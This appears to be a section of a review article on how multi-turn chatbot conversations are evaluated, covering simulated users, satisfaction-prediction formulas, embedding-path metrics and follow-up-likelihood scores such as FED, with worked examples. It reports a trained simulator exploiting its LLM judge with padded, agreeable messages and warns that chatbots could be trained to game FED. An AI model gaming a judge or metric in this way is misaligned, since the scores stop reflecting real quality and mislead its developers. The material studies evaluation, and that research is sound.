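The partner's quality matters too. One small chatbot said it was a sales manager at a trading company and stayed consistent with a strong partner. When a weak partner kept asking about its job, it later said it worked in the marketing department. A varied set of partners can expose such weaknesses, but all 24 are public chatbots from 2022 or earlier and would need replacing to test current systems. *Auto-Arena* (2024) instead has two current models answer a question and debate each other, and a committee of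 models judges them.

### A language model playing the user

A simulated user needs a goal, a persona and a rule for when to stop. Liu and colleagues took goals from their logs by summarising what each real user had wanted, such as a CV for a job as an accounts assistant. The persona was either "a human user" or a description that suited the goal, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The simulated user had to continue until the fourth turn, could then end the conversation by writing a special marker, and had to stop after the tenth.

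Dou and colleagues built much more detailed personas from their workers' conversations. For maths tutoring, a persona could list which concepts the person knew well, partly understood or struggled with. It could also describe habits such as asking for clarification and give a range for message length. If a worker's messages had been between 3 and 43 words long, the simulated user was told to write messages of between 1 and 45 words.

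In the dinner chat, the goal would be a three-course meal for four on Saturday, with one guest allergic to nuts. The instructions also need to specify when the simulated user mentions the allergy. If the user brings it up with every request, evaluators can't tell whether the chatbot would forget it.

### Do simulated users give the same results as people?

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce, but several have appeared since.

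Rankings of systems based on simulated conversations agree fairly well with rankings based on people's ratings. Dou and colleagues compared people's ratings of the nine assistants with the ratings GPT-4o gave after simulated conversations. They grouped the results by assistant and by task difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups per task. With basic instructions, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. With the best detailed personas, it was 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents.

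These results are probably optimistic. The personas came from the same human conversations that the simulated users were meant to reproduce, and a developer with a new system has no such conversations. The researchers also used this same correlation to choose the best of several persona designs. In document writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones, which any method could easily place last.

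Kirk and colleagues asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four models and rank them. They then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details and a statement of their values. The simulated participants put the four models in the same overall order as the people did, but they matched individual rankings much less well. A simulated participant ordered about 56% of pairs of models the same way as the real one, where guessing would give 50%. Each person's rankings matched their own ratings on about 79% of pairs.

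The overall ranking held up partly because the researchers shuffled the order in which participants saw the models. Simulated participants ranked the first model they saw as the best in 44.9% of cases and the last in 7.2%. Shuffling cancels this bias when results are averaged over hundreds of participants, but with a fixed order the bias could have decided the ranking.

Absolute scores are less reliable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as τ-bench customers on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it completed more with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. On tasks where their agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded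 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is expected, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row often go better on another try.

Neither τ-bench study tested several agents with human users, so their results don't establish whether the ranking of agents would change if people replaced simulated users. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

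The table shows some of the differences in behaviour behind these results.

| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written per conversation | 150 | 309 to 2,102 | Liu and colleagues |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that contain a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
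| Flattery and easy agreement (1–10) | 1.18 | 3.41 | Kirk and colleagues |
| Naturalness of the writing (1–10) | 7.28 | 2.27 | Kirk and colleagues |

Simulated users tend to give all the details at once and stay polite when something goes wrong, so an agent gets less practice with missing information and annoyed customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's own errors and too little on helping users who misunderstand or leave something out.

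Simulated users are also too similar to each other. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users often raised general policy topics such as universal basic income, while real participants also discussed abortion, immigration and recent news. Conversations about emotional wellbeing varied most among real people but were very similar in simulation, which is a problem for tests that use simulated patients or users in distress.

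The system also behaves differently with simulated users. When a real user became more flattering, the system tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, it tended to become less flattering. A test of whether flattery builds up over a conversation could therefore give the wrong result even if the simulated user's average level of flattery were corrected.

### Newer models argue more

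Most of these comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and some models no longer simulate overly agreeable users. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and asked several models to write the user's next message. Another model then judged whether the simulated user pushed back in each message.

Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge from the assistant and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's Luna 6, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Luna's replies depended more on whether the assistant was right. It pushed back after 21% of the challenges that a language model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user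 repeated the claim, but Luna corrected it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to challenges and endorsements more like people do, but pushed back about twice as often as people or more. Showing Luna real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still didn't respond more to challenges than to endorsements. Real users also sometimes leave, more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely stop replying.

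These results depend on labels from language models, and Huang did not have people check them under the same definitions. One of two other judging models found almost no difference between Luna and real users in how much a challenge mattered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a test of whether an assistant gives in to pressure needs a user who sometimes insists on a wrong claim, and Luna seldom does.

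### Training a simulator on what people write

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tried to make a model write more like a person. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict the next message in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people. They compared two ways of rewarding the model, each with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer.

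In the first method, the model wrote 16 possible messages, and an LLM judge compared each with the person's real message. The judge gave up to one point each for similar meaning and for including all the information. In the second method, the researchers trained the model directly to give the person's real message a higher probability.

Reasoning complicates the second method because many chains of thought could lead to the same message. If x is the conversation so far, y the person's message and z a chain of thought, the aim is to raise log p(y|x). The researchers instead raised a lower bound on it, the average of log p(y|x, z) over chains of thought that the model writes itself. Training rewards a chain of thought only if it makes the person's actual message more probable.

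| Training | Mean log-probability of the real message | Preferred over the real message |
|---|---|---|
| None | -3.56 | 36.5% |
| LLM judge, no reasoning | -4.4 | 0% |
| LLM judge, with reasoning | -10.2 | 0% |
| Real messages, no reasoning | -1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real messages, with reasoning | -1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the model became much worse at predicting what people write. It had learned to exploit the judge with long messages full of unnecessary agreement and extra details. In a blind comparison, two people never preferred its messages to the real ones. This happened even though the judge could see the real message each time as a reference answer. A stronger judge might have been harder to exploit, since this one was the same small model that the researchers were training.

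Training on real messages worked far better. The two methods that used them had win rates close to 50%, the level at which people have no preference between the model's message and the real one. The gap between the two methods is too small to matter in a test of 100 examples. But the test covered single messages in everyday conversations between people, while a simulated user has to pursue a goal with a chatbot over many exchanges.

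UserLM, a model trained on real users' WildChat conversations, shows how hard it is to both resemble real users and stay in an assigned role. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it came closest to real users on most measures, though it may have had an advantage because some of the test conversations also came from WildChat. When Zhou and colleagues had it play τ-bench customers, it scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people. The best simulated user scored 76.0, and one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. UserLM sometimes dropped its role and opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

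## Can the movement of a conversation be turned into numbers?

A program can measure many things in a transcript, such as how often the system has to correct a misunderstanding, whether the user's mood improves, and how far the topic moves. It is harder to decide how much each measurement should affect the conversation's score, for example whether ten extra messages are worse than one misheard city name.

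### Weights from users' ratings

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users' satisfaction settle that question. They calculate a conversation's performance as follows:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

κ measures task success, and each c is a cost, such as the number of messages. N puts the quantities on one scale by subtracting from each its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict how satisfied users said they were.

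The example is a telephone service for train times. The caller and the system have to exchange four facts: the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the time of the train. The evaluator writes down the correct facts before each test call. κ measures how well the facts exchanged match this key, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa. Agent A asks callers to confirm each fact. Agent B includes its guess in its next question and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong. The table shows averages for eight callers per agent.

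| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Messages | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Messages spent on repairing misunderstandings | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

In this example, the regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of messages drops out because it correlates with repairs at 0.91 and adds almost nothing to the prediction. Agent A succeeds more often, but agent B scores higher because its callers spend much less time on repairs. Task success and repairs together explain 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Walker and colleagues invented these data to illustrate the method, so the 92% is not evidence that it works on real calls.

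Once evaluators have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without asking users. Walker and colleagues warn against applying weights from one system or task to another without checking. PARADISE is also not fully reference-free, because it needs the key, although it needs no model replies. In the dinner chat, the almond cake would count as a failure only if the key listed the nut allergy. κ also does not distinguish between good and better solutions, so an agent that suggests a slow train gets as much credit as one that suggests an express.

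*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes PARADISE as a common baseline but says it does not suit more sophisticated chatbots and is now used much less. Researchers still predict satisfaction, now mostly with neural networks. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that a single outcome for a whole conversation can reduce the influence of the few replies that decided whether the user was satisfied.

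### Mood, meaning and effort

Open-ended chat has no answer key. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for signs of a good conversation in the messages themselves. They drew on psychological research linking shared laughter, similar language and follow-up questions to good relationships.

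| Feature | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | A model trained on tweets estimates how well each of 64 emojis suits a message, and a weighted sum turns the estimates into one number |
| Sentiment change | The user's sentiment after a reply compared with their sentiment before it |
| Sentiment range | The slope between the user's lowest and highest sentiment in the conversation |
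| Sentiment match | Similarity between the emoji estimates for the user's message and for the reply |
| Laughter | The number of times the user writes "ha" |
| Similarity of meaning | Similarity between the user's message and the reply, measured in four ways |
| Questions | Whether the reply contains a question word or a question mark |
| Length | The number of words the user writes |

A linear regression combines the features into one score:

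M_H = M₀ + Σ λᵢ × Mᵢ

Each M is a feature, each λ is its weight, and M₀ is a constant. As in PARADISE, the weights come from human ratings. Several features measure almost the same thing, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues advise against using the weights to rank the features by importance.

Online workers and people at the researchers' own institution talked to a chatbot for at least three turns and then rated it on 7-point scales, giving 565 ratings of 12 chatbots. In the 100 best-rated conversations, users wrote more and expressed more positive sentiment than in the 100 worst-rated ones, and the chatbot's replies were closer in meaning to the users' messages. Many users left after a negative message.

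### Why one feature can mislead

To measure how similar two messages are in meaning, a program turns each one into a sentence vector, a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

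Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the user's first message is U1 = (1, 0) and the chatbot replies with B1 = (0.8, 0.6). The user then writes U2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the chatbot replies with B2 = (0.8, 0.6). The similarity between message and reply rises from 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80 in the first exchange to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 in the second, which this feature counts as an improvement by the chatbot. But the chatbot repeated itself, since B1 and B2 are identical and have a similarity of 1.00. The score rose because the user moved towards the chatbot, perhaps by asking about what it had just said.

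A second feature that compares the chatbot's replies with each other would catch the repetition. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' score has no such feature, although they asked people to rate diversity.

### A chatbot scored on its own company

Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new human conversations for every new chatbot, so they applied the score to self-play:

1. Set aside one chatbot and fit the weights on people's conversations with the other 11.
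2. Let the chatbot that was set aside talk to itself 100 times, for 10 turns each.
3. Compute the features on these conversations, comparing consecutive messages, since there is no user.
4. Apply the weights and average the 100 scores.
5. Repeat for each chatbot and compare the 12 averages with the human ratings.

The Pearson correlation was above 0.7 for quality and above 0.8 for empathy. Older metrics, including the probability of the text under a language model and several measures of similarity to a reference, had correlations below 0.5.

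These correlations come from 12 chatbots, all of them weak, with average quality ratings from 2.0 to 2.9 out of 7. With 12 data points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the test cannot reliably distinguish 0.7 from 0.5.

The choice of chatbots raises a bigger doubt. Six had learned from film dialogue and six from Reddit, and the Reddit group had an average quality rating of 2.68, compared with 2.26 for the film group. A metric that gave every Reddit chatbot a 1 and every film chatbot a 0 would correlate with the quality ratings at 0.83. One of the older metrics, which measures how close a chatbot's replies are to the references, correlates with the ratings at 0.87 when calculated from the averages the paper lists for each chatbot. The published figures below 0.5 may come from a different calculation, such as one that uses individual ratings instead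 of averages. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the new score beats the old ones, or that it could rank chatbots trained on similar text.

Self-play also changes what the features mean. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that very high similarity between messages, or constant questions, could accompany less varied replies in self-play, even though both are good signs in conversations with people. They advise developers who want to train a chatbot on the score to calculate it from conversations with a different partner. A later experiment by Sato and colleagues moderately supported self-play, but used a different metric.

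Researchers have also gone back to changes in the user's mood. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) provides staged Chinese customer-service conversations labelled with the user's emotion in each turn, the changes between emotions and the user's satisfaction. Researchers can use these labels to train models to predict changes in emotion directly, without having to infer the changes from emojis.

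### The path and the pace

Sentence vectors turn each message into a point and the conversation into a path. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used such paths to predict satisfaction with a current voice assistant. Their method, TRACE, measures how much the assistant repeats itself, how closely each message follows the one before, how far the conversation strays from the user's goal, and how long the speakers take. It calculates the distance between two vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

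Crowdworkers held about 2,100 conversations with the assistant, averaging 8.7 turns. They stated their goal in their own words and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table shows how some of the features related to the ratings.

| Feature | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Highest similarity between any two replies | Falls as similarity rises |
| Number of turns | Falls as the conversation gets longer |
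| Average similarity of the user's messages to everything said before | Falls as similarity rises |
| Average distance of the user's messages from the previous reply | Rises with distance |
| Change over time in the distance between message and reply | Falls if replies drift away from the messages |
| Typical pause between turns | Best in a middle range |

Repetition has a large estimated effect, and predicted satisfaction falls by half a point if the highest similarity between two replies rises by 0.1. The two vectors in the worked example would show the repetition, because the highest similarity between replies is 1.00, even though the distance between message and reply falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

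Gooding and Grefenstette then tested whether the features could tell which of two conversations a user had preferred. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the ratings of all users but one and used it to score the remaining user's conversations. They repeated this for 76 users, covering 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings. For comparison, a language model scored each transcript with a whole number from 1 to 5.

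| Model | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Path and timing only | 68.20% |
| Language model reading the text | 70.04% |
| Both combined | 80.17% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two models could be due to chance, but the gain from combining them is significant. The features did better than the language model on creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5%) and worse on accessibility support (70.6% against 75.1%), where users more often say outright whether they are satisfied.

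Path and timing therefore carry information that this language model's scores did not capture, but the test favoured the features. The random forest was trained on hundreds of rated conversations with the same assistant, while the language model had only a prompt and had to answer without reasoning first. The language model could also give only five different scores, so many pairs must have tied, and almost any additional number would help to separate them. The features might add less to a stronger judge's scores.

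"Without text" needs some qualification, because although the random forest never reads the words, another model has to turn them into vectors first. The features also use the user's stated goal and the exact times of messages, which public collections of chats often lack.

### What a cohesive conversation looks like to a user

Gooding and Grefenstette report a negative coefficient (−3.04) between semantic cohesion and satisfaction, although they write that more cohesion means higher satisfaction. The coefficient is also negative for education and casual chat. Their definition of cohesion may explain the negative sign. They measure the similarity between a user's message and everything said before it, so a user who has to ask the same question three times produces a very cohesive conversation. The positive link between satisfaction and the distance from the previous reply fits this explanation,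 because a satisfied user can move on. This kind of similarity score measures whether people stay on the same topic, which is only part of what raters mean by coherence.

The study also looked at pairs of features. When replies became less relevant over time, high cohesion made satisfaction even lower, which the researchers call a "coherently wrong" effect. Satisfaction was also low when a good first reply led into an erratic conversation, and high when a poor start led into a stable one. These patterns are plausible but uncertain. The researchers ranked all the candidate pairs by effect size and discussed the top four, which tends to pick out exaggerated effects. The largest effect spans 12.03 points of satisfaction on a scale whose ends are 4 points apart, so the fitted curve must reach values that no real rating could.

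### How far a conversation travels

A simpler use of the path is to ask whether a conversation gets anywhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MPCEVAL*, developed scores for conversations with three or more speakers, including two for conversations without an agenda. Progression distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors of the first and last messages, divided by the number of messages:

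PD = ‖e(u_T) − e(u₁)‖ / T

Here e(u) is the vector of a message and T is the number of messages. The second score, harmonic mean progression, averages the distances between consecutive messages, giving small distances extra weight so that one large distance can't make up for distances near zero.

In the worked example, the first and last messages are √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 apart, and dividing by four messages gives 0.16. The net distance was already 0.63 after the first reply, and the user's second message and the repeated answer did not increase it. The steps between messages are 0.63, 0.28 and 0.28. Their harmonic mean is 0.35, which is lower than the ordinary average of 0.40 but far from zero, because the user's message separates the two identical replies.

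Zhang and colleagues compared conversations among groups of people solving a card puzzle with conversations that six language models wrote for the same puzzle. The progression distance was 0.85 for people and ranged from 1.13 to 1.65 for the models. If the vectors have length 1, as is usual, these figures cannot have been divided by the number of messages, because two such vectors are at most 2 apart and the human conversations had about 30 messages. The harmonic mean was 0.87 for people, within the models' range of 0.81 to 1.02.

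People took steps of about the same size as the models did but ended closer to where they began. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as more conservative progress and conclude that human conversation should not serve as a gold standard. But a group working on four cards has good reason to keep returning to them, so a short net distance can also be a sign of focus. Progression distance also depends only on the first and last messages, so a final "thanks, bye" could change it more than everything in between. Zhang and colleagues have not yet checked the scores against human ratings, so a higher score can't yet be taken to mean a better conversation.

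Distances also depend on the model that produces the vectors. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studies language models that talk to each other, and it found the same overall pattern with a second vector model. However, its measure of how far GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash converged was 52.8% with all 768 numbers in each vector and 72.5% with the vectors reduced to two dimensions. Plots that show conversations as lines on a page use such reductions and can exaggerate how close two speakers come.

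Even a reliable measure of distance doesn't explain why a speaker moved. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an exploratory analysis of spoken conversations with a language model, found that users moved further from the starting point than the model did. In one condition, the model began to move towards the user in later turns. It might have been flattering the user, responding to a good argument or following a change of subject.

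### Comparing a conversation with others

A number such as 0.85 means more if an evaluator knows what good conversations look like. Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics*, compare how two conversations unfold, whatever their topic. Their measure, ConDynS, works as follows:

1. A language model summarises how the speakers interact and leaves out what they talk about.
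2. It turns the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as a sarcastic reply followed by an attempt to calm things down.
3. For each pattern, it checks the transcript of the other conversation and gives a score from 0 to 1. A pattern loses points if it appears out of order or separated from the pattern before it.
4. The program averages these scores, repeats the procedure in the other direction, and averages the two results.

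If the three patterns of the first conversation score 1, 0.5 and 0 against the second, their average is 0.5. If the patterns of the second conversation average 0.7 against the first, the final similarity is the mean of the two averages, 0.6.

No collection of conversations has labels for this kind of similarity, so the researchers built their own test from 50 discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each discussion, a language model wrote one conversation with the same dynamics and another with the dynamics of a discussion that had a different outcome. When all three conversations had the same topic, ConDynS picked the one that matched the original's dynamics in 92% of cases. In the hardest condition, where only the wrong conversation shared the original's topic, ConDynS was right in 86% of cases, while plain cosine similarity between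 transcripts was right in 2%. Vectors of whole transcripts evidently reflect mostly the topic, which is a reason for caution about path measures too.

The test is small, and it probably favours ConDynS, because both the measure and the test conversations start from summaries of dynamics. The researchers also used ConDynS to divide 200 real discussions from ChangeMyView into two groups. Users there can award a mark to someone who persuades them to change their mind. In one group, 34% of the discussions had earned the mark, compared with 1% in the other.

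Jung and colleagues suggest using the measure to compare therapy conversations led by people with those led by AI, but they have not tested it on chatbots. An evaluator would first have to choose a set of good conversations, and that choice would determine what counts as a good score.

The Conversational Distribution Score, which Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems*, introduced in September, makes this choice explicit. It needs no model answer to any particular message, but it does need a body of human conversations, so it is only partly reference-free. For each feature, the score asks whether a system's behaviour is closer to a set of good human conversations or to a contrasting set:

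CDS = 100 × d(T, A) / (d(T, R) + d(T, A))

T is the system's distribution of a feature, R is its distribution in the good conversations, and A is its distribution in the contrasting set. A score of 100 means the system matches the good conversations, and 50 means it is equally far from both sets. To calculate the distance d, the program sorts the values in the two sets being compared, pairs them in order, and takes the square root of the average squared difference.

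Suppose a voice assistant pauses for 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 seconds before replying. In the good conversations the pauses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and in the contrasting set they are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The distance to the good conversations is √((0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 3) = 0.24, and the distance to the contrasting set is √((0.64 + 0.64 + 0.25) / 3) = 0.71. The score is 100 × 0.71 / (0.24 + 0.71), or about 74.

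The score uses eight features of pace, rhythm and turn-taking, and the researchers report two features of meaning separately. The good conversations were 88 long recordings that their speakers had rated as successful. For contrast, the researchers tried one set of moderately successful human conversations and one of synthetic conversations. They then scored 296 calls with voice systems from Google, OpenAI, Inworld and xAI, and compared the scores with 1,026 votes from listeners on which of two calls sounded more human.

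| Score | Correlation, human contrast set | System pairs in the right order | Correlation, synthetic contrast set | System pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features combined | 0.22 | 5 of 6 | 0.27 | 3 of 6 |
| Length of syllable-like units | 0.50 | 4 of 6 | 0.62 | 5 of 6 |
| Meaning | 0.08 | 4 of 6 | −0.24 | 1 of 6 |

Syllable length predicted listeners' votes much better than the combined score did. That could help a developer find out why a system sounds artificial, but Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues don't claim that correcting syllable length would make a system sound more human. Five correct pairs out of six is weak evidence, since a random ordering of four systems does at least as well one time in six. Changing the contrasting set also changed the order of the systems. Using only the first minute of each call did not consistently reproduce the ranking from full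 calls, even with all 56 callers.

### Errors that leave the numbers unchanged

None of these features measures whether a statement is true. Suppose the chatbot in the dinner chat had proposed a lemon cake instead of the almond cake. Both suggestions answer the request for a dessert, both take the same time to write or say, and their sentence vectors would probably be close together. The path, the pace and the user's next message could all be nearly identical, although only one of the cakes is dangerous. Likewise, a wrong train time or a wrong dose of medicine could produce nearly the same features as a correct one if the chatbot states it politely and on topic.

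ConDynS deliberately leaves out subject matter, so a correct explanation and a false one can have the same dynamics. Progression distance can even score a false claim higher than a true one, if the false claim brings in a new subject and the true one repeats an old subject. PARADISE can detect an error only if its key contains the correct fact.

Fitting the features to users' ratings solves this only when users notice the mistake. The woman in the dinner chat might overlook the almonds, thank the chatbot and give the conversation a 5. A model trained on her rating would treat the pattern of that conversation as a sign of success.

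## Can a model's guess at the user's next words score a conversation?

When something goes wrong in a conversation, the user's next message often shows it. If the woman in the dinner chat had spotted the almonds, she might have written "I told you one of them can't eat nuts". In 2019, Eskenazi and colleagues used such messages to judge replies. But users don't always comment, and no user message follows the last reply in a conversation.

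Mehri and Eskenazi therefore use a language model in place of the user. Sato and colleagues used their metric, FED, to score chats between chatbots. FED takes a fixed list of possible reactions and calculates the probability the model assigns to each one, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

### How FED calculates a score

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities for all the words in a sentence gives the sentence's log-likelihood, a negative number that is closer to zero for more likely sentences. FED uses it as follows:

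1. For each quality, the researchers wrote up to four positive follow-ups and between one and four negative ones. They adjusted the wording slightly on ten of the conversations in the FED dataset.
2. DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, reads the conversation and supplies the log-likelihood of each follow-up as the user's next message.
3. The score for the quality is the sum for the positive follow-ups minus the sum for the negative ones.
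4. The overall score is the average of the scores for the separate qualities.

In symbols, where c is the conversation, p a positive follow-up, n a negative one and D the log-likelihood:

score = Σ D(c, pᵢ) − Σ D(c, nᵢ)

To score a single reply, FED applies the same formula, but for most qualities the model reads only that reply, without the earlier messages.

The follow-ups in the table are the ones FED uses for likeability and consistency, but the log-likelihoods are invented. The second chat is like the dinner chat, except that the chatbot remembers the allergy and the number of guests.

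| Follow-up | Type | Dinner chat | Second chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great talking to you. | Likeability, positive | −8 | −6 |
| I like you! | Likeability, positive | −9 | −8 |
| You're super polite and fun to talk to | Likeability, positive | −16 | −15 |
| I don't like you. | Likeability, negative | −10 | −12 |
| You're not very nice. | Likeability, negative | −11 | −13 |
| You're not very fun to talk to. | Likeability, negative | −14 | −17 |
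| That's not what you said earlier! | Consistency, negative | −12 | −15 |
| Stop contradicting yourself! | Consistency, negative | −13 | −16 |

For likeability, the dinner chat scores −33 − (−35) = 2 and the second chat scores −29 − (−42) = 13. For consistency, they score 25 and 31. The dinner chat's 25 for consistency looks far better than its 2 for likeability, even though the chatbot forgot two things the user had said. The consistency score is higher only because that quality has no positive follow-ups, so the formula subtracts negative numbers from zero. FED scores can therefore be used to compare two conversations on one quality, but not to tell which quality of a conversation is best.

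The overall score also depends on how many follow-ups each quality has. Averaging the raw scores gives every follow-up equal weight, so likeability, which has six, tends to count for more than consistency, which has two.

### What Reddit taught the model

Mehri and Eskenazi tried four versions of DialoGPT and compared each version's scores with people's ratings of the same 124 conversations. The best version's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.443 with the overall ratings of whole conversations and 0.209 with the overall ratings of single replies. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the whole-conversation correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.6.

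FED did best on topic depth, where one version of the model reached 0.522 and the version with the best overall result reached 0.476. Its highest results were only 0.251 for coherence and 0.116 for consistency, and the consistency result is indistinguishable from chance. The highest result for each quality was picked from four, so it probably slightly overstates FED's performance.

Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the pattern to what people write on Reddit. Some posts are interesting and others dull, and the replies reflect this. Almost all posts are understandable, so the training data contains few complaints that one wasn't. Many people take part in each discussion, and few of them point out that someone has contradicted an earlier post, so the model had little chance to learn when "Stop contradicting yourself!" is a natural reply. Negative follow-ups are also more informative than positive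 ones, because people object to irrelevant replies but seldom praise relevant ones for their relevance.

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on ten datasets and found weaker results for FED, which two of the three researchers had built. On FED's own dataset, its correlation fell to 0.320 for conversations and 0.095 for replies. On 2,200 chats between real users and the chatbots in a research competition, its correlation was 0.120, but no other metric exceeded 0.14. On replies from five other datasets, its correlation was zero or slightly negative. Most of the metrics did best on the data their makers had first tested them on.

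Mehri and Eskenazi also warned that developers could game the score by training a chatbot to write replies that invite particular reactions. They recommended using FED to check and tune models during development, not to replace human ratings.

### Five complaints

De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, tested how useful each of FED's 63 follow-ups was by correlating its likelihood with people's overall ratings. The correlations averaged 0.39 for negative follow-ups and 0.24 for positive ones. "Wow! That's really cool!" was almost useless, with correlations of 0.04 for replies and −0.08 for conversations.

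Their metric, FULL (Follow-Up Log-Likelihood), keeps only five follow-ups, all of them complaints. The user calls the reply irrelevant, calls the system confusing, boring or uninterested, or asks what the system means. FULL sums the log-likelihoods of these complaints and treats a conversation as better the less likely they are. It doesn't score separate qualities, because follow-ups that FED had assigned to one quality often matched people's ratings of another quality better. The complaint "You're really boring" may therefore be mainly a sign of general displeasure, which casts doubt on FED's separate scores too.

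FULL also measures the likelihood of the follow-up alone, whereas FED, according to De Bruyn and colleagues, in practice measured the likelihood of the conversation and the follow-up together. This makes little difference for likeability, because the conversation's own log-likelihood is added three times and subtracted three times. For consistency it is subtracted twice and never added, so a conversation could score well simply because it was long or unlike anything on Reddit.

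| Metric | Replies | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| FED, as Mehri and Eskenazi reported it | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| FED, as Yeh and colleagues retested it | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| DynaEval, a trained metric and the best in that retest | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| FULL | 0.51 | 0.69 |

FULL's lead is smaller than it looks, because De Bruyn and colleagues chose both the follow-ups and the language model, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, by their results on the same 124 conversations they used for the comparison. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since most of the negative follow-ups had correlations of 0.5 or more on their own. One of them, "That's not really relevant here.", reached 0.70 for conversations, as much as the five together. But they did not test FULL on other data, and FED had done much worse on other data.

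None of the five complaints fits the dinner chat well. An almond cake is relevant to a question about dessert and is neither confusing nor boring. The user would naturally object to the nuts, and a fixed list can't contain that objection.

### Does the reply belong to this conversation?

FED reads the earlier messages and the reply as one text. Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, wanted to measure how the two interact. Pointwise mutual information compares how probable two things are together with how probable they would be together if they were unrelated. The conditional version, C-PMI, does this for the history r and the reply x, given a particular follow-up h:

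C-PMI(r, x | h) = log [ p(r, x, h) × p(h) / (p(r, h) × p(x, h)) ]

To estimate it, a program joins the pieces of text in four combinations and takes the average log-probability per word, LL, of each:

C-PMI = LL(r, x, h) + LL(h) − LL(r, h) − LL(x, h)

If the four averages, in this order, are −2.1, −4.0, −2.3 and −2.6, the result is −2.1 − 4.0 + 2.3 + 2.6 = −1.2. Ren and colleagues interpret a high value to mean that the follow-up is probably not a reaction to how the reply and the history fit together. They replace the negative log-likelihood in FED with C-PMI, so a high value for "That's really boring." raises the reply's score and a high value for "That's really interesting!" lowers it. Since each average covers a different number of words, C-PMI only approximates mutual information.

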